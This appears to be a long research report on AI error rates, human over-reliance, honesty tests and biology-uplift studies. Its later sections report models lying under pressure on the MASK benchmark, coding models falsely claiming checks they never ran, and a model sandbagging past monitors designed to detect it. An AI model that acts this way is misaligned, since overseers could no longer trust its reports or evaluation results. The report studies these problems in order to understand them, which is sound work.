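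OpenAI's comparisons of its newer transcription models with Whisper provide a partial record for speech recognition. They are good evidence that the newer models invent fewer words, but not that models report fewer sounds or sights that aren't there.

For omni-modal models, the closest thing to a series comes from academic benchmarks that different teams reused. The table compares Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model from 2025, with the best model on AVHBench in 2024 and with Gemini 1.5 Pro on CMM. The ranges for Qwen are the results that two teams got without any correction method.

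| Test | 2024 model | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVHBench, invented sounds | PandaGPT, 61.3% | 67.6–73.0% |
| AVHBench, invented sights | PandaGPT, 58.5% | 74.1–80.7% |
| CMM, sounds suggested by the picture | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 58.3% | 64.5–69.3% |
| CMM, sights suggested by the sound | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 86.3% | 71.8–72.3% |

After correction for guessing, Qwen's score on the AVHBench questions about sounds was between 35% and 46%, up from PandaGPT's 23%. But PandaGPT was a weak baseline because it had no audio in its training. On CMM, the newer model was better at saying a sound was absent when only the video suggested it, but worse at saying an object or event was absent from the video when only the audio suggested it. Because the models come from different companies and differ greatly in size, these comparisons can't show how much any one developer's models have improved.

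Gemini 3.1 Pro caught false visual details in questions about films far more often than false audio details, but the study included no earlier Gemini model, so its results can't show whether performance changed between generations.

Newer models do score higher on broader tests of understanding, as in the rise of more than 20 points between two Gemini models on two versions of MMOU. *OmniVideoBench* (2025), another such test, has 1,000 questions about 628 videos lasting from a few seconds to 30 minutes. The questions test skills such as counting, locating things and working out causes, and are meant to require both sight and hearing. The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered about 59% correctly.

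A model could score higher on OmniVideoBench without hallucinating less. A model that picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice test may have invented a sound, missed one, or heard everything and miscounted. A model could also raise its score by getting better at ruling out unlikely options.

### From typed questions to live video and sound

No published test shows that the gains in factual accuracy on text carry over to live video and sound. To show this, researchers would have to give two generations of the same model matched questions in text, recordings and live streams, and count the false statements in each.

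*XModBench* (2025) provides part of that design. It contains 60,828 multiple-choice questions in which the same content can appear as text, a picture or sound, in both the question and the options. For example, a question about a barking dog might use the words "a dog barking", a photograph of a dog or a recording of a bark, and the options could be in either of the other two forms. If the model recognises the dog in one version but not in another, the form of the input is the likely cause, since the content is the same.

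Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did substantially worse when content came as sound instead of text. It was also less consistent when a picture supplied the context than when text did, and it scored below 60% on questions about space and time. A model's accuracy on typed questions therefore probably overstates its accuracy on the same questions asked through recordings. However, the study compares forms of input within a model and doesn't track whether the gap narrows between generations. Because it used recordings, it also doesn't cover the timing errors that a live feed adds.

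Some of the models whose factual accuracy is best documented can't be given such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol accept only text and images, according to 凤凰网. When OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, it left out all the multimodal ones.

Delegation could bring some of the gains into live products. If a caller asks GPT-Live about the maximum dose of a medicine and it passes the question to GPT-6 Astra, the answer can benefit from Astra's greater factual reliability. But Astra works from the conversation that the developer's program sends it. If the live model heard "fifty milligrams" when the caller said "fifteen", Astra can give an accurate answer to the wrong question. A better text model reduces factual errors in delegated answers, but it doesn't correct perceptual errors unless it detects that the request makes no sense.

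The available comparisons of live models measure abilities such as following instructions, web research and turn-taking, rather than hallucination. Google and OpenAI have both clearly improved their live models on these measures, but neither has published how often successive versions report sounds that did not occur.

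## What rarer errors do to the people who rely on a model

Even where error rates have clearly fallen, as they have for short factual questions, the harm from errors may not have fallen as much. A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it without noticing the mistake. The number of undetected errors is:

undetected errors = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions, it gets 5% of them wrong, and they catch 80% of the errors. That leaves 1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10 undetected errors. The table shows what could happen when a better model replaces it.

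| | Answers | Error rate | Share caught | Undetected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| New model, same checking | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| New model, no checking | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| New model, same checking, five times the use | 5,000 | 1% | 80% | 10 |
| New model, no checking, five times the use | 5,000 | 1% | 0% | 50 |

Fifty undetected errors aren't necessarily worse than ten. The risk of an undetected error is 1% per answer in both the first and last rows, and the extra 4,000 answers may have replaced guesses or worse sources. But people are worse off with the better model if they used to get those answers from a more reliable source.

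### How much checking is worth the time

A person can check less without being careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reviews AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible, including time spent later on missed errors. A draft contains an error with probability q. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, fixing it takes R minutes, and missing it loses the worker c minutes later. If a draft contains an error, the chance of still missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ).

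The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. This gives:

V = κ × ln(q ÷ b), where b = κ ÷ (c − R)

At that point the worker misses a share b ÷ q of the errors, so the share of drafts with an undetected error is q × (b ÷ q) = b, which doesn't depend on the model's error rate, q. If q is below b, checking isn't worth the time at all.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600 minutes, so b is about 0.85%. The rows below show the formulas' results for three error rates.

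| Error rate | Checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors in 1,000 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

Moving from the 5% model to the 1% model saves the worker eight minutes per draft, but just as many errors go undetected, although people usually expect a more accurate model to reduce them. The undetected error rates are equal because of the assumed detection curve, and would differ with other curves.

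Trusting the model too much is worse. If the worker believes that the 5% model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, they won't check, and 50 errors per 1,000 drafts will get through. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Few people are likely to do that before relying on a chatbot.

Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so evidence about people has to come from elsewhere. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

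### Rare targets and reliable machines

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in that study rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

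Over 1,000 displays, that means missing 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and three of ten when they are rare. People were about four times as likely to miss each target when targets were rare, but they missed far fewer overall. So the low-prevalence effect alone would reduce the benefit of a large fall in errors, but not cancel it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards. It is also hard to correct. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

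A person using an AI assistant may not think there are any errors to look for, whereas someone searching a display knows that searching is their job. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias: commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, someone makes an omission error if they pour coffee from a cracked French press because a camera assistant didn't mention the crack.

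Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because errors were common in this experiment, it shows how strongly bad advice can mislead experts but not whether they would be misled more if errors were rarer.

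Dell'Acqua tested that directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and earned a bonus for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system, followed the AI less often and made more accurate judgements. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with any AI did better than those without one, and those with the perfect AI did best. A better model can therefore lead to slightly worse decisions over part of the range, but people are not generally better off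 with a bad one.

### Experiments with chatbots and agents

People seem to use a tool more when they have seen it make fewer errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

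Cutting the errors by four fifths raised the bids by only 29%, so this experiment is little evidence that use would rise fivefold. But it measured a single session, and over months people may start using a reliable tool for many more things. The people who saw one failure may even have trusted the tool too little, since a tool that succeeds nine times in ten was worth up to 45 cents per attempt to them if their prompts were as good as those in the demonstration.

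How well people can learn a chatbot's reliability depends heavily on whether anyone tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed some of them with an adviser. In the first, 123 psychology students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students learned the right answer after each conversation.

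In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. It changed the student's mind 95% of the time if it had been right in the first four conversations, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. The student felt unsure about the final question, which made persuasion easier.

When people received feedback, Jones and colleagues' overall figures were 67% for consistently accurate assistants and 21% for consistently wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which they treat as no real difference. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

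These assistants were trying to persuade and were always wrong, which makes them very different from a model with a 1% error rate. People probably still need feedback with such a model, but someone whose chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers rarely gets evidence of an error, and people often ask chatbots about things they have no other way to judge.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how a visible failure affects later checking. They gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the supplied checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

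Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They caught the defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. This is weak evidence for any precise claim about how fast vigilance fades. But if it does fade after a single success, people using an agent that fails once in 100 tasks will rarely be on guard when it fails.

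### When people adjust well

Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI's recommendations caught most of its mistakes and were generally more accurate than either people or the AI working alone.

Distrust can also be a bigger problem than overtrust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, but they missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from its advice. They did much worse when an AI agreed with their wrong answer.

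*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that gathers information before a medical consultation, also found no sign that doctors simply adopted the chatbot's output. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. However, this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

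Difficulty may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions like these, where people are least able to catch them.

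Changing how a system presents its answers can reduce over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who judged whether sentences were true. Showing them an AI's full output without its confidence led them to rely on it too much, but showing two outputs that argued for different judgements seemed to reduce this. Making people accountable for accuracy also leads them to check more, according to a 2000 study cited in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026).

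General warnings look less promising. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and to think critically, but many still accepted false answers. Better displays can also backfire. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who were given a clearer view of an agent's requirements and assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

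Feedback on real results has the best support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain part of the increase.

### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

A spoken answer is harder to check than a written one because the listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence. Utz's *Hearing or Reading* describes an experiment with information about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical ones. People noticed contradictions like this less often when listening than when reading.

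Utz gives two reasons. Speech is harder to process, and a human-like voice makes the exchange feel like a conversation, where people tend to assume what they hear is true.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,165 US adults. One group read a simulated chatbot's answers, and another read the same answers while a synthetic voice spoke them. The second group rated the answers as more accurate. The text was still on the screen, so a voice can raise trust even when it doesn't make the answer harder to reread.

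The voice did not raise ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness or change whether people said they would check the answers elsewhere. But what people say about checking may differ from what they do.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* also found that people judged information more credible when they listened to it than when they read it. But participants watched or heard someone else's apparent conversation with the system rather than having their own. None of these three studies tested a full-duplex model or required participants to act on an answer quickly.

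Live video can make checking easier or harder. A sighted cook who hears that the gas is off can look at the knob, which takes less effort than checking a fact about medicine. But a driver who hears a warning about a cyclist may have under two seconds to react, which is too little time to check whether the model is right.

### Blind users of camera assistants

Blind and low-vision people use camera assistants to learn what a sighted person could see, so they often can't check the answers by eye. They may be able to check some answers by touch, such as whether a gas knob is off, but not the expiry date on a carton of milk.

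Many users find these tools valuable despite their errors. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that AI can describe images on demand on a scale that sighted helpers can't match. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) cites a diary study in which participants generally viewed the system favourably, even though it sometimes gave wrong answers or none. Their views can't show whether the answers were accurate, because they may not have noticed the mistakes.

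Users' confidence doesn't seem to be a useful guide either. According to *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), when blind and low-vision participants believed a recognition tool's output, they were almost as certain of it when it was wrong as when it was right. When little is at stake and blind users learn that an answer about an image was wrong, they often blame their own photograph, in which case they won't learn from the mistake to be more careful with the model.

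Users check a tool by testing it on something they already know, using touch or another sense, asking a sighted person, or trying a second device. They can also spot an error when an answer doesn't fit the setting. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) gives the example of an accordion in a kitchen. An invented kettle would be much harder to catch, and a strong language prior tends to produce that kind of error.

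The same paper proposes showing users how descriptions from several models differ, since disagreement can reveal a possible error. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, such as reporting a kettle that isn't there. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of the photo-description service Be My AI, suggests photographing an object from several angles and looking for details that recur, though more descriptions may also mean more hallucinations. It also suggests passing the AI's answer to a remote human assistant, who can check it properly, though this is less convenient.

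Checking a model's answers can take a long time. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) interviewed blind people who used AI for technical support and had to test its instructions with a screen reader. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer. One participant repeated some faulty steps two or three times, thinking they had missed something.

In Lijo's example, if finding an error takes 25 minutes instead of five, the break-even rate b rises from 0.85% to about 4.2%. At a 5% error rate, even a worker who judges perfectly when to stop checking would then miss about 42 errors in 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. Making answers easier to check could therefore help blind users as much as making the model more accurate.

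Live video adds its own problems. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) tested ChatGPT's live video with eight blind or visually impaired people. The participants told ChatGPT about their impairments, but it never fully adapted to them.

Because blind users can't see the scene, they may also ask about something that isn't there. *VIABench* (2026), which uses videos from blind people, reports that open models hallucinated badly when asked such questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better at correcting the mistake. The paper bases this comparison on selected examples rather than a measured rate.

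### When a lower error rate reduces harm

With a better model, undetected errors fall in number only if:

fall in error rate > growth in use × growth in share of errors missed

Each term is a ratio. If errors become five times rarer, use doubles, and people miss twice the share of errors, the right-hand side is 2 × 2 = 4 and the total falls by a fifth.

People who already catch few errors lose little by checking less as errors become rarer. Suppose a blind user catches 10% of a camera assistant's errors. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, undetected errors fall from 45 to at most 10 per 1,000 answers, even if the user stops checking completely. The benefit is less certain for people who now catch most errors, as a careful programmer might. Someone who catches 95% of errors misses 2.5 per 1,000 answers at a 5% error rate, but would miss 10 at a 1% error rate if they stopped checking.

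There is good evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI, and reasonable evidence that they check less when it seems reliable. How much less they check when the error rate falls from 5% to 1% is still mostly a guess, because most of the experiments with AI used error rates of 10% or more, and the visual-search studies that went down to 1% didn't involve AI advice.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. If a blind user gets accurate answers about cereal boxes for months and then starts asking which of two pill bottles to open, the number of undetected errors may fall while the harm they cause rises.

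## What fewer errors and new senses mean for tests of honesty and dangerous capability

A model that makes fewer mistakes can prevent accidents, but it is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Fewer mistakes can look like greater honesty, though a model that rarely gets facts wrong may still mislead people when it has an incentive to.

### Do truthfulness tests measure safety?

Researchers often treat tests of truthfulness as tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these and other safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation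 between models, so they used it as a measure of general ability. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56 on it, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Next, they ranked the models by general ability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

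The correlation is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when they are opposite. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on truthfulness. Two models each differ by one place between the rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60 = 80%.

The table shows some of the results. The researchers scored every test so that a higher result is safer.

| What the test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
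| --- | --- |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP) | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions written to elicit false answers that many people believe. Its correlation with general capability is 81.2%, so a developer could expect a higher score simply from training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety. The last row shows the other half of their argument, that the models that scored best on truthfulness also tended to have the most knowledge of biology that someone could misuse.

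How closely calibration correlates with accuracy depends heavily on how calibration is measured. The correlation was only 20.1% when the researchers used the gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right, but 95.5% when they used the Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right.

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it knows more answers, which is a gain in capability, or because it declines to guess, which is a change in behaviour closer to calibration. Most of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 on SimpleQA came from declining to answer, though recognising the limits of one's knowledge is arguably an ability too.

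These correlations come from models released by 2024 that differed enormously in size, and almost any test of knowledge would separate such models by ability. The relationship may be weaker among today's leading models. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the most accurate model doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate.

### The case for counting reliability as safety

A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot invented a number is harmed even if a larger model would have given the right one. Preventing that error makes the patient safer, whether the improvement comes from a safety team or from more training data.

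*Safetywashing* accepts part of this, noting that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if misused. Its main concern is how researchers spend their time. If models will become more reliable anyway as they grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth leaves unchanged or makes worse, such as the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

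Both positions seem right, but they apply to different decisions. A hospital choosing between two models should count a lower error rate as a safety benefit, as long as staff keep checking the output. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't use the same figure to offset the risk of misuse, because misuse endangers different people and greater reliability may increase that risk.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

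To tell a lie from a mistake, a test of honesty has to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The researchers give the model a prompt that contains a reason to say something false about a fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it calls for a yes-or-no answer. If the replies to these neutral questions agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model works out what each reply asserts, and a program compares the results.

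The table shows how this would work for the poverty question.

| Neutral replies | Reply under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is the reply a lie? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Inconsistent | Not above 5% | No clear belief | No |

The third row describes an honest mistake. In the fourth, the model has no settled belief to contradict, like the chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. A model could stop making both kinds of error and still lie as often as before.

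Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The remaining replies were evasive or came from models with no clear belief. Among 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%).

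Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which counts every example without a lie as honest. Suppose a small model has a clear belief on 50% of the facts and a large one on 90%, and each lies in half of those cases. The small model will lie in 25% of all examples and the large one in 45%, even though they respond to pressure in the same way. The result is still good evidence against the idea that more accurate models are automatically more honest.

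It is less clear what kind of dishonesty MASK measures. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of MASK prompt, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to write disinformation. A model that complies may help its user deceive other people, but that doesn't show that it would deceive the user. Other prompts do test this, for instance by giving the model private facts and encouraging it to tell the user something different.

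MASK uses only text. A video version would need to give the model a reason to misdescribe a clip, and also ask neutrally what the clip shows. That would help determine whether a model that accepts a false detail about a film has failed to perceive the real detail or is going along with the user, which Nguyen and colleagues' probes did not settle.

### False reports of finished work

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra misleads users separately from whether it makes factual errors. One evaluation gave the model coding tasks and checked its final message for false reports, such as claiming to have run a check it never ran or to still be working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a test with a broken search tool, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra.

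Neither figure is a hallucination rate, because these tests compare the model's account with what happened during the task, while a factual test compares its answer with facts about the world. A reply can pass one kind of test and fail the other, as these possible replies from a model with a broken search tool show.

| Reply | Factual test | Broken-search test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the right answer from memory and doesn't mention the search tool | Right | Fail |
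| Gives a wrong answer but explains that search wasn't working | Wrong | Pass |
| Explains that search wasn't working and declines to answer | Abstained | Pass |

The figures aren't rates of lying in MASK's sense either, because OpenAI's tests don't first establish what the model believes. In ordinary text, a statement that the tests pass often follows finished code, so a model may produce one for much the same reason that it invents a birthday. The effect on the user is the same whether or not the model is lying, and OpenAI treats misreporting as serious because people can't supervise work that a model misreports.

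The ratios also don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to produce false reports and left out an instruction that its own products use to discourage such reports, so the rates should be lower in everyday use.

The broken-search result didn't last. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about three times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model can therefore do worse on this test, which makes it more informative about safety than a test that mostly tracks ability. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The two increases may share a cause, such as a greater tendency to answer when the model should admit a problem, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

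### Wrong answers on purpose

Honesty also affects tests of dangerous capability, because those tests assume that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform in an evaluation, the model could evade even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found that some models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had not seen a model do so intentionally without being told.

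AISI also found that monitors sometimes confused sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on difficult tasks. If models make fewer honest mistakes, deliberate ones should stand out more. A tester who sees a strong model fail an easy biology question would then have good reason to investigate, whereas a few years ago such a failure would have been unremarkable.

### Twenty steps in a row

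People have argued that an unreliable model gives little help with dangerous work, because a complicated project has many steps and a novice who can't recognise the model's mistakes may fail at the first one. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also starts from the premise that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, but uses it to argue that safeguards at several points can prevent the harm.

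If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is:

P(all steps succeed) = pⁿ

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

A rise in per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% would look small on a benchmark, but it would more than double the chance of completing 20 steps without an error, from 36% to 82%. A safety argument that relies on a model making errors therefore weakens quickly as errors become rarer.

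Even a model's abstention could help someone with bad intentions. If the model says it doesn't know how to do one step of a procedure, they can look for another source instead of following a wrong answer and perhaps losing weeks. So a lower hallucination rate can make a model more useful for dangerous work without adding to its knowledge.

The calculation is only a rough guide, though, because real steps aren't equally difficult or independent. The same average success rate can go with very different chances of completing a project. If 19 of 20 steps always succeed and one always fails, the average is 95%, but nobody will ever complete all 20. If a model instead gets every step right in 95% of projects and every step wrong in the rest, the average is again 95%, and so is the chance of completing all 20 steps.

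People can also notice errors and try again. Suppose they catch a share r of the failed steps and repeat each of those once, with the same chance of success. The chance of getting through a step becomes:

chance per step = p + (1 − p) × r × p

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time (p) and the user catches 80% of its errors (r), the success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. That is almost as good as using a model that gets each step right 99% of the time but whose errors nobody catches. A model's mistakes therefore offer little protection against an experienced biologist who can recognise most of them, but more against a novice who has no other way to find out what went wrong.

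A novice can fail even with correct instructions. Suppose they carry out each correct instruction properly only 90% of the time, and nobody catches any errors. Raising the accuracy of the instructions from 95% to 99% then increases the chance of completing 20 steps from 4% to only 10%. The benefit of a better model therefore depends on whether it can also improve how people do the physical work, which a written test can't measure.

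### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test of practical laboratory knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published it in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, its 322 multiple-choice questions were developed with 57 virologists and cover problems that come up in practical work. Many of the questions include images.

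In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so that result is out of date.

Developers still use the test, but sometimes only part of it. Reflection AI ran only the text part on its new open-weight model for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It left out 172 of the 279 questions (62%) because they need images. A score on the remaining 107 may fairly measure what a model can do from a written description, but it doesn't show whether the model could work out what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment.

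Experts scored 21.1% on the text part, so a model could score twice as high and still get more than half the questions wrong. A model that beats the experts may therefore still be too unreliable for someone to follow through a long project. The questions are hard, however, and a model may be much more accurate on routine steps.

AISI has tested models with questions that imitate a novice who gets stuck while following a protocol and sends a photograph with a request for help, such as interpreting an equipment reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions. AI models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, about a year after they first did so on written troubleshooting questions. During that year, a text-only test would have overstated how well models could help someone who relied on photographs.

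AISI also measured what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one virology task, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's chance of success was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 54% of the AI group would have. The 95% confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small effect, but writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could complete the experiment.

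### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

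The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, but they could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

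| Result | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row was the main result, and it represents only four people with AI and five without. The difference in the second row just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference in the third row met it. People with AI also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so AI seems to have helped people make progress even when they didn't finish.

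The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference to completing the core tasks, because so few people completed them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

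Model errors explain part of the disappointing result. In a task that required people to choose materials, the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it but asked for the right materials about as often. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, so a trial with models from 2025 may understate the help that people could get now.

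Hong and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks make models look more capable than they are because experts write the questions. A virologist knows which details to mention and can tell when an answer makes no sense, while a novice may not know that anything has gone wrong, let alone how to describe it. This gap could persist even if the model answered every well-written question correctly.

### Photographs and live guidance

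A camera could help with that problem, because a novice can show what they are unable to describe. In the trial, 60% of the people with AI uploaded images for the models to analyse. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to complete the cell culture task, but people who were struggling may have uploaded more images, which would hide any benefit. AISI found in its own studies that novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. That result could exaggerate the benefit, because more capable or motivated people may have asked more questions.

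Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text. A recorded video can't respond to what the viewer is doing, but a model with a live camera feed could in principle detect that someone was holding a tool incorrectly.

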